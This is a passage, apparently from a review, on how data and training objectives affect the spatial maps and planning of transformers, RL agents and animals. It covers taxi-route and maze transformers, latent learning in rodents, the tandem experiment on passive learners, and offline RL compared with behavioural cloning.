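| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
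| Random walks, narrower network | 384 dimensions | 28.4 billion | 99.7% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| The same with next-latent prediction | 384 dimensions | 28.4 billion | 99.9% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The second and third rows are the best comparison because these networks have the same size and the same loss. Too little training cannot explain the weaker map of the network trained on noisy shortest paths, since it processed almost twice as many tokens. However, it was trained on 1.7 billion tokens five times, while the random-walk network was trained on 4.7 billion tokens once, so the random-walk network had almost three times as much distinct data.

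The datasets also covered the city differently. Random walks began at every intersection equally often, while the efficient routes connected places where taxi passengers had travelled. Some intersections may have been rare in the efficient routes because few passengers went there. Training a model on shortest paths between randomly chosen intersections would show how much of the difference comes from the shape of the routes and how much from uneven coverage.

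The low percentages also depend on the method used to read the network's activity. Beckmann and colleagues identified an intersection by comparing the network's current activity with the average for each intersection. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, this method found the right position 53.9 per cent of the time. A trained linear probe found it 92.3 per cent of the time, so the network does contain information about where the taxi is.

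That information about position has less influence on the shortest-path network's moves, though. In the test scenes, editing the taxi's position made this network act as if the taxi were in the new place 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 31.5 per cent for noisy shortest paths and at least 82 per cent for all the random-walk networks. One plausible reason is that on a fixed shortest route, position is easy to infer from the origin, the destination and the number of moves so far. A probe can recover the position, but the network can do without a representation of the intersection that works the same way on every route. On a random walk, the network can only determine the taxi's position by tracking its moves.

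All these networks, even those with a poor map, learned a goal compass, a representation of the goal's direction that affects their moves. The compass is slightly more accurate in the networks trained on random walks, so goal-directed routes are not needed to learn it. Every random walk came with its destination, so these networks also learned to imitate a traveller who would end up at the stated goal, and knowing the goal's direction helped them predict the moves.

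The random-walk network could also travel efficiently. It normally took routes 3.7 times as long as necessary, as expected from its training data, but Beckmann and colleagues found a single direction in its activity that controls how much it wanders. When they shifted the activity along this direction, the average length of successful routes fell to 1.26 times the shortest possible, while the share of rides ending at the goal dropped only from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent. The network therefore wandered partly because it imitated its data, not because it didn't know how to reach the goal. This does not prove that it compares future routes, since knowing only the direction of the goal can be enough to produce fairly short ones.

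### Predicting the next internal state

The last row of the table adds next-latent prediction, a method from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2026). The network has to predict both the next token and its own next latent state, which is its internal activity one step later. In the taxi task, that activity should depend on where the next move leads. The extra loss therefore rewards the network for representing the connections between intersections, even when it could predict the next token without them.

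The narrower random-walk network is the right baseline because it had the same size and amount of training. Next-latent prediction raised the accuracy of the street probes from 81.9 to 94.8 per cent, its largest improvement on any measure in the table. It also reduced position errors from 0.56 to 0.24 per cent of steps, but the share of these errors from which the network recovered within five moves fell from 91 to 77 per cent. Performance on detours changed by only one percentage point.

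The two ordinary random-walk networks differ more, by 14 points on the detour test. The narrower one trained for six passes over the same data instead of one, which may account for some of the gap. The wider network responded more reliably to edits of its position but left the streets more often, so a better internal map and better navigation are not closely linked here.

### Accurate prediction without a route

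A network can also predict almost perfectly but be of little use for finding a route. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random walks through rooms of 15 by 20 squares, each in one of four colours. At each step, the network received the colour of the current square and the walker's action, and predicted the next colour. Because many squares looked the same and one patch of 16 squares occurred twice, the network had to use the history of the walk to work out the walker's position.

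An ordinary transformer predicted 99.0 per cent of the colours correctly. To test planning, Dedieu and colleagues took two positions that were 300 steps apart on a new walk and looked for a shorter route between them. They generated 100 random continuations from the transformer and kept those that appeared to reach the target. They found a shorter route in only 29.5 per cent of problems, and these were still about 17 times as long as the shortest possible routes.

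Random sampling is a poor way to search, so this result is weak evidence of how much the transformer knew. In a second, more informative comparison, Dedieu and colleagues made the network compress its history at each step into one of 1,000 codes before predicting the next colour. They counted how often each code followed another after each action, built a graph from the counts, and ran a standard shortest-path program on it. They could then use the same search method to compare different training objectives.

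| What the compressed network predicted | Next-colour accuracy | Problems with a better route |
|---|---|---|
| Next colour | 98.9% | 6.6% |
| Next colour and next code | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Next three colours | 99.1% | 99.6% |

A network that predicted only the next colour could use one code for two distant squares with the same colours around them. This created shortcuts in the graph that did not exist in the room. Predicting three steps ahead, or predicting the code for the next step, made the network give such squares different codes. With either addition, it found the shortest possible routes. All three versions predicted the next colour almost equally well, so their accuracy did not indicate which ones would find the shortest routes.

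All of these networks learned from passive exploratory data, without training on goals. The version that predicted three colours could find shortest routes that avoided a particular colour where possible, although it had never practised this, because the solver could apply the new condition to the same graph. In this case, an accurate map and a separate planning program were enough to handle new tasks without further training. In further experiments, the system handled rooms with new colours if it had trained on enough different ones.

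### When efficient routes are the better data

The training objective can matter just as much when all the training examples are solutions. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 100,000 mazes with their solutions, giving them a complete description of each maze. The test mazes were new, so the networks could not rely on a stored map.

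In next-token prediction training, the network receives the correct route so far at every step. In a long corridor, the next move is obvious from the last one, and only the junctions require planning ahead. A network can therefore get most training steps right without learning how to choose at junctions.

Nolte and colleagues compared next-token prediction with an objective called MLM-U. MLM-U hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to almost all, and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. To fill in the tenth move without seeing the ninth, the network has to use the maze. On 20-by-20 mazes, the network trained with MLM-U found the exact solution every time, while the one trained on next-token prediction found it 20.6 per cent of the time. On 30-by-30 mazes, the figures were 93.8 and 18.8 per cent.

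Both networks had eight million parameters but different architectures. Nolte and colleagues used a standard language-model design for next-token prediction because it had done better at that task than the two-part design they used for MLM-U. The difference in architecture is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap, although they did not test every combination of objective and design.

More informative examples can also help. On another set of 30-by-30 mazes, a next-token network with 175 million parameters solved 19.3 per cent after training on solutions alone, and 70.2 per cent when the examples also included the steps of a search algorithm. A much smaller network trained with MLM-U solved 85.5 per cent without the search steps. Poor planning after next-token training on efficient routes therefore depends on what the examples contain and what the network has to predict from them,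 and is not a general limit of goal-directed examples.

Training on efficient routes can also work better than training on random walks in a direct comparison. In *Learning to Navigate Wikipedia by Taking Random Walks*, Zaheer, Marino and colleagues (2022) trained networks to follow links from one paragraph of Wikipedia to another. At each step, the network chose a link based on the text of the current and target paragraphs. One network imitated random walks whose last paragraph served as the target, another imitated shortest paths, and a third learned by reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the networks on a separate part of Wikipedia with 200,000 paragraphs, where each target lay at the end of a random walk of 5, 10 or 20 steps.

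| Success rate by length of the walk to the target | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of random walks | 85.3% | 76.4% | 67.5% |
| Imitation of shortest paths | 86.7% | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 40.2% | 41.6% |

The advantage of shortest paths grew with distance. In random-walk training, every link taken is labelled as a step towards the target, even in detours and loops, so many of the examples are misleading. Short walks leave less room for detours and loops. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation of random walks raised success on the longest walks only from 67.5 to 68.1 per cent. Zaheer and colleagues attribute the weak result of reinforcement learning to its sparser feedback, since imitation had an almost unlimited supply of examples with a correct answer at every step.

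Random walks were still the practical choice for the whole of Wikipedia, which had 38 million paragraphs, because computing enough shortest paths would have taken too long. The random-walk approach, with far more data and with text representations trained for the task, reached targets 20 steps away 92.2 per cent of the time.

In Manhattan, the shortest-path network was also excellent at its own task until it was forced off its route. The Wikipedia network is less vulnerable to this because it reads the current paragraph at every step, so after a bad link it can choose again based on where it is. The taxi network sees only its origin, its destination and its past moves, so it has to work out its position, and random walks give it far more practice at that. This may be why random walks helped so much in Manhattan while efficient routes worked better on Wikipedia, although the two experiments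 differ in too many other ways to be sure.

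## Experiments: animals and simulated agents that gather their own data

Animals and many simulated agents choose where to go as they learn, unlike the transformers in the grid and taxi experiments. Long before neural networks, psychologists asked whether an animal can learn the layout of a place without a reward, and whether it has to control its own movements to learn from what it sees.

### Rats without food and kittens without control

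In *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930), Tolman and Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. Until then, the third group made about as many wrong turns as the group that never found food. Soon after the food appeared, it made as few as the group that had found food every day. The rats in the third group had learned something about the maze without showing it, which psychologists call latent learning.

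Critics pointed out that the experimenters took every rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which may have been a small reward. The sudden improvement doesn't prove that the rats had a map, since knowing which alleys were dead ends would be enough to explain it. The rats also chose every turn themselves, so the experiment tested learning without reward but not passive learning.

In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Held and Hein tested whether kittens need to control their own movement to learn to guide it by sight. They raised ten pairs of kittens in darkness, apart from daily sessions in a cylinder with striped walls. In each pair, one kitten walked around a central post, and its movements swung a basket that carried the other, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to stretch out their paws towards an approaching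 surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither until they had spent about two days moving freely in a lit room. Ostrovski and colleagues modelled their paired networks on this design.

However, a carried kitten has little reason to pay attention. Walk, Shepherd and Miller reported in the 1980s that kittens that could not walk around but had moving toys to watch also learned to avoid the drop. The tests required kittens to connect sight with their own movements, which the carried kittens had never practised. The carried kittens' failure is therefore weak evidence about how well they could represent their surroundings.

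### Exposure without reward in mice

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, compared what changes in the brains of mice with and without reward. The mice ran through two virtual corridors whose walls showed different natural textures, such as leaves and circles. One group could get water in one of the corridors. Another group ran through the same corridors for a similar length of time without water. Neither group had much control over what it saw, because the corridors were straight, moved at a fixed speed while a mouse ran fast enough, and stopped when it did not.

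The researchers recorded between about 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. They measured how well each neuron distinguished the two corridors by

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ½(σ₁ + σ₂),

where μ is the neuron's average activity in a corridor and σ its standard deviation. After about two weeks, many more neurons in the medial visual areas had a d′ of at least 0.3 in either direction, and the increase was similar with and without reward. It did not occur in mice that had run through corridors with plain gratings, so familiarity with the equipment cannot explain it.

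The rewarded mice later learned a finer distinction. They stopped licking in a new leaf corridor that never gave water, and their neurons came to respond differently to the new and old leaf corridors. The same neural change appeared in the unrewarded mice, for which the difference had no consequences. Only the rewarded mice had a signal in the anterior visual areas that rose while a mouse waited for water and fell when the water arrived.

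Zhong and colleagues then tested whether exposure helps with a later task. Eleven mice ran through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through the gratings, and five had no pretraining. When water became available in one textured corridor, only the mice pretrained on the textures distinguished the corridors on the first day they had to lick for water. All three groups did well by the fifth day, so exposure made learning faster without a clear effect on the final result. The researchers had recorded neurons in different mice, so the experiment doesn't prove that the changes in the medial areas caused the faster learning.

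A similar effect occurs in hearing. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, Schmid, Haziq and colleagues (2023) trained mice to go left when a sound rose in pitch and right when it fell. Some mice also heard about 3,600 such sounds a day in their home cages, either before the main training or during the same weeks. Both groups learned faster than mice given only the training, which caught up after three more weeks.

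The main comparison includes only 17 mice. Schmid and colleagues divided each group into fast and slow learners and focused on the fast ones, even though the statistics did not justify dividing the group without exposure. The nine slow learners showed the same trend, but the differences were not significant.

To find out what kind of learning could produce this pattern, they built five small networks that all combined supervised learning, which uses the correct answers, with unsupervised learning, which uses only the sounds. Earlier exposure to the sounds did not help the simplest network, which had a single layer. Its unsupervised rule found the line along which the sounds varied, but was as likely to label the rising end "right" as "left". Earlier exposure helped a network with two layers, as long as the first layer learned from the sounds alone and the second learned which side to choose.

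However, the first layer kept only the direction in which the sounds varied most. When the difference between rising and falling sounds lay in another direction, the layer discarded it, and passive exposure made learning worse. A version that kept several directions avoided this problem but, unlike the mice, benefited much more from exposure before training than from exposure during training. A network whose first layer learned from both the sounds and the correct answers matched the mice best. With alternating sessions, the two kinds of learning changed its parameters in more similar directions, so fewer exposures were enough.

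In these models, passive exposure helps because it organises the input in a way that happens to suit the task. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* gives some independent support for the idea that the mouse visual system learns like this. It found that the network that best predicted activity in mouse visual cortex had learned from images without labels.

### Runs to an obstacle's edge

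Exposure alone may not be enough for an animal to learn a route. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) placed mice in a circular arena with a shelter and an obstacle for 20 minutes, then removed the obstacle and played a threatening sound. Many mice ran first to where the obstacle's edge had been, rather than straight to the shelter. They had memorised that place as a subgoal, an intermediate point on the way.

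During exploration, the mice made one or two spontaneous runs to the edge. In some groups, the researchers interrupted certain runs with a light that activated part of the motor cortex for two seconds, making the mouse stop and turn. The table shows how often mice later fled towards the missing edge. Each group had eight mice.

| Runs interrupted during exploration | Escapes | Towards the missing edge |
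|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 42% |
| All runs from the threat area to the edge | 23 | 13% |
| The same, but only after two crossings | 23 | 65% |
| Runs from the edge to the shelter | 23 | 55% |
| Runs to the edge from the threat zone, but not from beside it | 19 | 63% |

Mice whose runs to the edge were blocked explored the obstacle, its edge and the rest of the arena as much as the others did, but they lacked the experience of running directly to the edge. The other groups also received the stimulation, so neither the light nor a learned avoidance of the edge explains the result. The groups are small, though, and the difference between 42 and 13 per cent has a one-tailed p-value of 0.03.

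Simple repetition of successful actions does not explain the behaviour either. In the last group, mice fled to the edge from places where the researchers had blocked every earlier run to it. Across all the experiments, a mouse's position relative to the obstacle and the shelter predicted its route better than its distance from where its earlier runs had started.

Shamash and colleagues compared the mice with several reinforcement learning agents in a simulated arena. An agent that immediately updated its map and searched it for the shortest route was too flexible to match the mice, going straight to the shelter in 94 per cent of simulations once the obstacle was gone. Ordinary Q-learning kept its old route, as many mice did, but it learned a long detour around the blocked line when the researchers simulated the partial blocking used with the last group. It reproduced the mice's direct route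 only when it treated whole regions of the arena as single states, so that practice near the threat zone counted as practice inside it.

The final agent combined slow learning over regions, practice runs and a faster backup system for when the slow system had no good action. The researchers assembled it to fit four experimental conditions, so it shows that this combination is sufficient to fit them, but not that mice use it.

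In the simulations, the choice of exploratory movements could also greatly affect how quickly an agent learned. An agent based on the successor representation, which learns where each action tends to lead over many steps, needed 125,000 steps of random exploration to learn an escape route, but only 20,000 when practice runs to the edge and the shelter were mixed in. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Structured exploration allows biological brains to learn faster than AI* (2023), Tiago Branco, who led the study, attributes part of animals' speed to this kind of exploration. But how the learner represents space also mattered. Practice runs reduced ordinary Q-learning's requirement only from 45,000 steps to 30,000, while dividing the arena into regions reduced it to 2,500 without any practice runs.

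### An agent that switches between exploring and seeking reward

The balance between exploration and reward is hard to vary in animals without changing anything else. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, did this with a simulated agent. Its maze, modelled on a real labyrinth for mice, was a branching tree of 127 nodes with a reward at one of the 64 dead ends. At each node, the agent could go left, right or back.

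The agent's network predicted the next node and the chance of a reward there. Before each move, it formed an internal prediction of the transition, called the prior. After the move, it formed a second estimate that took the actual next node into account, called the posterior. The loss was

L = L_x + βL_KL + λ_r L_r + λ_s L_sparse,

where L_x is the error in predicting the next node, L_KL the difference between posterior and prior, and L_r the error in predicting reward. The last term keeps the internal activity small.

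When exploring, the agent favoured moves whose outcomes it expected to reduce its uncertainty about the transition the most. When seeking reward, it averaged its recent reward predictions for each node, spread these values along the connections it had observed, and moved to the neighbouring node with the highest value.

At each exploratory step, the agent switched to seeking reward with probability p. It kept seeking until it reached the reward, then had to explore for seven steps before it could switch again. With p = 0.05, it explored for about 20 more steps on average before switching. All agents had the same network, loss and maze, and only p varied.

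The higher p was, the worse the agents predicted transitions, because they saw less of the maze. The error measure is balanced across transitions, so good predictions on a few familiar paths could not mask poor predictions elsewhere. However, agents reached the reward fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. Agents that only explored had no tendency to return to the reward. Those that sought it too often relied on incomplete value maps and rarely visited the places that would have corrected those maps. Many never learned where the reward was.

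The poor result at p = 0 reflects the agent's behavior as well as the quality of its model. An agent that never seeks reward takes a long time to reach it, however good its model is. Comparing how useful the models are for planning would require every trained agent to seek the reward in the same way.

### The shape of the internal map

Shilova and colleagues also compared the networks' internal predictions, using three measures of whether the arrangement of these internal states matches the maze.

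- Depth alignment takes a stretch of path that leads steadily into or out of the maze and finds the main direction in which the internal states vary along it. It is 1 if the order of the states in that direction matches the order of the nodes' depths.
- Transition consistency is the share of a state's nearest neighbours that belong to moves in the same direction, inward or outward.
- Tortuosity is the length of the path through the internal states divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A straight path scores 1, and a path of length 6 whose ends are 2 apart scores 3.

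Averaged over 30 runs, agents that explored more did better on all three measures. The loss did not directly reward this geometry, so it came from the paths the networks trained on.

The experiment gives no direct evidence that a tidier map makes planning more general. The reward stayed in the same place, and the maze has no loops, so only one route connects any two nodes without doubling back. This leaves no shortcuts or detours for an agent to find. Moving the reward after training would have been a simple first test.

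Shilova and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on the recorded paths of real mice, using a separate network for each mouse. They measured exploration by the entropy of the mouse's visits,

E = −Σ p_i log p_i / log 127,

where p_i is the share of visits to node i. It is 1 if the mouse visits all nodes equally often and 0 if it stays at one. The mice's values were similar to those of agents with p between 0 and 0.025. Networks trained on the paths of more exploratory mice had better geometry on all three measures. For a mouse that kept returning to the water, the network predicted the path to the water well but organised the maze as a whole less clearly.

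These networks had no influence on the mice's routes, so they were passive learners. They still showed the same pattern as the agents, which suggests that coverage matters more for this geometry than control over the data. This result is only an association, since the mice decided how much to explore. The study also contains no neural recordings from the mice, so it does not show that exploratory mice have better maps in their brains.

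### Exploring first and receiving the goal later

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar et al., 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, a neural network agent that explores without rewards. The agent trains several predictors of what will happen next and uses a world model to plan towards situations where they disagree, since disagreement indicates that it still has something to learn there. Once a reward function is available, the agent trains a policy on experience generated by the world model. On simulated control tasks with images as input, it performed almost as well as an agent that had received rewards from the start.

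Yarats and colleagues showed experimentally that exploratory data can also serve offline learners without a world model. Both approaches handle new goals in one familiar environment. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) considered many environments, which may need different amounts of data. Their algorithm, WAKER, estimates the world model's error in each environment and collects more data where the error is large. WAKER produced more robust policies than several baselines and generalised better to environments outside the training range.

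The method rests on a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, an agent that plans perfectly inside its world model has a regret of at most

4γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε the model's average error under the exploration policy that makes this error largest. The error is the total variation distance, the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcomes. With γ = 0.9, the total reward cannot exceed 10, so the bound says something only if ε is below about 0.028. It is more useful as a reason to reduce the largest error than as a guarantee for a particular agent. It also assumes that the network's internal state captures everything relevant in the agent's history.

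Even when the data cover an environment well, what a network retains can depend on its loss. In *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) varied the loss while keeping the source of the data the same. Their agents learned to find a hidden reward on an eight-by-eight grid from movements generated by a random policy. Some agents used only Q-learning, while others also learned to predict their own next internal state.

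All versions could solve the task with a large enough network, but those with the prediction loss learned it faster and needed fewer internal units. Their internal states also reflected the layout of the whole grid, whereas those of networks trained with Q-learning alone tended to give extra space to the area around the reward. When Fang and Stachenfeld made the results of actions less predictable, the prediction loss no longer gave an advantage.

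They then moved the reward, froze the part of the network that represented the agent's position and retrained only the part that computed values. Agents trained to predict further ahead learned the new goal faster. With one-step prediction, the internal map tended to be correct locally but distorted overall, so distant corners could have similar representations. This is direct evidence that a prediction loss can help with new goals on a familiar map. However, the agents still had to retrain for each new goal before they could find a route to it.

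### When a selective model is enough

A learner with only one goal may not need a complete map. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, studied a simulated bacterium that seeks the source of a chemical. It senses only whether it is facing higher or lower concentrations, and it can either run forward or tumble into a random new direction. Its model consists of the probabilities that each action will leave it facing higher or lower concentrations.

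Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. One agent chose actions that it expected to lead to higher concentrations, another chose actions that it expected to teach it the most about its model, and a third acted at random. The fourth added the first two criteria together. All four agents then used this combined strategy to try to find the source from 400 units away. Differences in performance therefore came from their models, unlike in the maze experiment.

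The combined strategy produced useful models in the fewest steps, although they were less accurate overall than those from random or purely information-seeking behaviour. They mainly captured what happens when the bacterium runs towards higher concentrations, which is most of the information it needs. When the researchers reversed the goal before training, the agents learned about running towards lower concentrations instead.

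Goal-seeking alone was the least reliable strategy. After 4,000 learning steps, 36 per cent of these agents failed to get 50 units closer to the source in the test, and further training did not help. All agents that used the other three strategies passed. In one failed model, the agent expected tumbling to work better than running even when it already faced the right way, so it kept tumbling and never found out that it was wrong. Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". When they let an agent with such a model use the combined strategy, it tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn about tumbling. Then it tried running, and its model quickly improved.

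Tschantz and colleagues conclude that such models support good behaviour because they represent the world inaccurately. But the accurate models also worked and just took longer to learn, so their results support a more modest claim, that the benefit comes from using limited experience to learn about relevant events and not from the errors themselves. Purely goal-seeking agents had the least accurate models overall, yet predicted the results of their own chosen actions best. An agent can therefore have a low prediction error on its usual behaviour even when its model has large gaps.

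The bacterium's world is also very small, with two situations and two actions, so random behaviour soon covers every combination. In a larger environment, agents that sought information learned much more accurate models than agents that acted at random. No agent had to pursue a new goal with a model it had learned for an old one, which is the case where a selective model should perform worst.

### Latent learning in networks

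The rats had learned information before they had any use for it. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that neural networks are often bad at this. A network that stores what it learns only in its parameters tends to miss information that its training task does not need, even if a later task will need it. In the well-known reversal curse, for example, a language model that has learned from its training data who someone's mother is cannot name the mother's child.

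In the building with 16 rooms, a network might train only on finding the kitchen, along routes that pass the library. Its data include the library's location, but its loss may never reward it for storing that location in a form it can use to go there. Adding a prediction loss, as in Fang and Stachenfeld's agents, can make the network store more of the layout during training.

*Latent learning* proposes storing the experiences themselves, in an episodic memory, and putting relevant ones back into the network's input when a new task arrives. The network then doesn't have to work out in advance which details will matter. This helped networks generalise in the paper's experiments, but the retrieval system was idealised and always found relevant experiences. A practical system would have to identify them itself, for example by recognising that an old walk to the kitchen is useful for finding the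 library.

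## Experiments: control policies trained with and without interaction

The carried kittens saw what their partners saw but could not influence it. With artificial agents, researchers can give an active and a passive learner exactly the same experience, then change one factor at a time to find out what the passive learner lacks.

### The tandem experiment

Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of agents on 57 Atari games. Both used Double-DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a deep network estimates the value of each action from the screen. The active agent played the game, usually taking the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. It kept its latest million steps in a replay buffer, and both agents trained on the same batches from this buffer in the same order. The passive agent played only in tests, which did not add to its training data. At the start, the two networks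 differed only in their random initial parameters.

The passive agents generally failed to learn from the same data that their active partners learned from. *Pong* was an exception, probably because it has only three actions and few mistakes in it are irreversible. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Two agents choosing at random among four actions would disagree about as often, although many Atari games have more than four. The agents' estimates were similar for the actions the active agent normally took and differed more for the others.

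Small errors in the estimated values of rarely used actions can make an agent perform much worse. Suppose an agent with four actions usually takes the one it prefers, but picks one of the four at random on 1 per cent of its visits to a state. Each of the three other actions then appears in the data about once in 400 visits. If the preferred action has a value of 10 and one of the others has a true value of 7, a network that estimates the worse action at 11 will choose it. An active agent that makes this mistake soon gets the poor result and lowers its estimate. A passive agent makes the mistake only in tests, then returns to training on data that rarely include the action.

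In the forked version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, froze it and made a copy with the same parameters. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy trained on the frozen agent's games. The copy started as a good player and learned from data that its own initial policy had produced, yet its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It declined more slowly when it trained on the last million steps before the freeze, which contained a greater variety of actions because they came from many slightly different policies.

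### The search for a cause

One suspect was bootstrapping, the use of a network's own estimates as training targets. In Double-DQN, the target for an action is

r + γ Q̄(s′, a*),

where a* is the action that the network currently rates highest in the next state, and Q̄ is an older copy of the network. If the network overrates a*, the error enters the target and can spread to earlier states. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and the errors grew during training.

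Ostrovski and colleagues then gave the passive network the targets computed by the active one. This stopped the overestimation but closed only a small part of the gap in scores. In another forked experiment, they removed bootstrapping and used supervised regression to train the copy to predict the total reward that followed each recorded action. Its predictions became accurate on the data, but its play still collapsed. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the problem but is not its main cause.

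Several tests suggest that narrow data is the cause instead. Passive agents did better relative to their partners when the active agents acted randomly more often. More random behaviour also made the active agents play worse, which could have narrowed the gap by itself. But in the forked version, where the starting performance was fixed, more random data also helped the copy keep its skill. Having the game occasionally repeat the previous action at random did not help, since this adds few new actions to the data. A larger replay buffer slowed the passive agent's decline but usually did not prevent it, and extra training on the same data made the decline worse.

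The most effective remedy was to train the passive agent partly on its own experience. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the training data came from the agent's own play, and disappeared at 50 per cent. As with DAgger, the training data then included the learner's own mistakes, but the agent learned to correct them from rewards instead of expert labels.

Narrow data does more harm to a neural network because the network shares parameters between actions, so training on common actions also shifts its estimates for rare ones. In a table with a separate entry for every state and action, training on one entry does not change the others. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the active network's values for all actions, including those missing from the data, the gap between the two networks shrank greatly and closed completely in some games. They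 also varied network size on simpler control tasks, but the paper's main text and appendix report opposite effects of depth and width, so those results are hard to use.

### What the passive networks represented

The tandem effect concerns how well agents act, so it doesn't prove that passive learning produces poor representations. The best evidence that it does comes from an experiment in which Ostrovski and colleagues had the passive agent use the first few of the active network's five layers and train only the rest. The more layers the two agents shared, the better the passive agent played, and when it trained only the final layer, it matched the active agent.

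This shows that a passive learner can make good use of features learned through interaction. The passive learner's own features may still contain the necessary information, however, because sharing layers also leaves fewer parameters that can distort the values of rare actions. Ostrovski and colleagues favour this explanation, based on the number of parameters. A more direct test would be to freeze the passive network's lower layers and train a new final layer on them through interaction.

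They did test whether features learned for playing are simply a bad starting point for predicting rewards. A network trained from random parameters learned to predict the total rewards in the data accurately, but never played better than chance. A network can therefore have a low prediction error on recorded behaviour and still be useless for control, as the imitators with causal confusion were.

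*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that passive agents' representations had lower rank than their active partners'. Rank measures how many independent directions the internal activity uses, but finding out whether that activity contains the position of the ball or the layout of a maze would require probes like those used on the taxi networks.

### A tandem with a world model

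*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a learned world model solves the problem. It might, because the rules of an environment do not depend on who collected the data. The experiments covered 31 simulated tasks and used DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy entirely on experience generated by its world model. One offline agent received the active agent's batches in their original order, as in the tandem experiment. Another could draw on all of the active agent's data from the start.

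Both kinds of offline agent often did worse than the active one. In a small maze with a fixed start and goal, only the active agent reached the goal. The places along its final route had appeared in the training data a median of 650 times. For the two offline agents, the medians were 54.5 and 37, so their policies had led them into areas where the world model had little training data.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to uncorrected errors in the world model. A policy trained in imagination tends to find states where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. An active agent then visits those states and collects data that correct the model, while an offline agent keeps training on the same false prediction. Even giving the offline agents the active agent's world model throughout training did not fully remove the gap. That model had been corrected in the states the active agent's policy visited,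 and another policy may visit different ones.

Exploration data reduced the problem, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough for good performance. An agent that collected new data when its world model made large errors could match the active agent with extra interaction equal to only about 6 per cent of its offline dataset. These results, like those of Yarats and colleagues, suggest that a learner does not need to choose its data if the data cover the situations its own policy will create.

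### How offline RL avoids bad guesses

Since ordinary Q-learning fails so badly on narrow data, offline RL methods usually limit what the policy can do where the data are thin. Policy-constraint methods keep it close to the actions in the dataset. Conservative methods deliberately underestimate the value of actions with little data. One version, analysed by Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, repeatedly calculates

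Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) − b(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q(s′, a′),

where r and P are estimates from the data and b is a penalty that shrinks as the action appears more often. If the penalty were 1/√n after n examples, an action with an estimated value of 0.8 and 400 examples would score 0.75. An action with an estimated value of 1 and a single example would score 0. The agent may miss a good action this way, but it no longer chooses actions merely because it knows little about them.

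Behavioural cloning avoids the same danger by imitating the data, so it is a natural rival. Kumar and colleagues compared the two for tasks with a total reward of at most 1. Without constants and logarithms, their upper bounds on the reward lost are

- (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N for behavioural cloning
- √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N for conservative offline RL

Here N is the amount of data, |S| is the number of states, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective length of the task. C* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the pair occurs under the optimal policy to how often it occurs in the data. It equals 1 if the data come from the optimal policy.

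For 16 rooms, a length of 10 and a C* of 1.02, 10,000 examples give bounds of 0.12 for cloning and 0.14 for offline RL. With a million examples, the bound for offline RL falls to 0.013, but the bound for cloning only falls to 0.10, because more data only makes the clone a more exact copy of an imperfect demonstrator. With perfect demonstrations, no offline method can beat cloning in the worst case, because the rewards give no information about states that aren't in the data.

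Some tasks are easier for offline RL than the worst case. In a wide corridor with a narrow doorway at the end, for example, many directions lead to the exit, and only the doorway requires precision. Kumar and colleagues call states like the doorway critical states and proved, under simplified conditions, that offline RL can do better than cloning when they are rare. Offline RL can use rewards to find any action that is good enough, while cloning trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrator's exact choices even where they don't matter.

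They also argued that offline RL with noisy data can beat cloning with the same amount of expert data on long tasks. This theoretical argument relies on a bound for cloning that grows with task length, but Foster and colleagues later showed that this growth is often avoidable. The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives success rates for three simulated robot tasks, with conservative Q-learning (CQL) as the offline RL method.

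| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp an object | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close a drawer, open another, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object, open a drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

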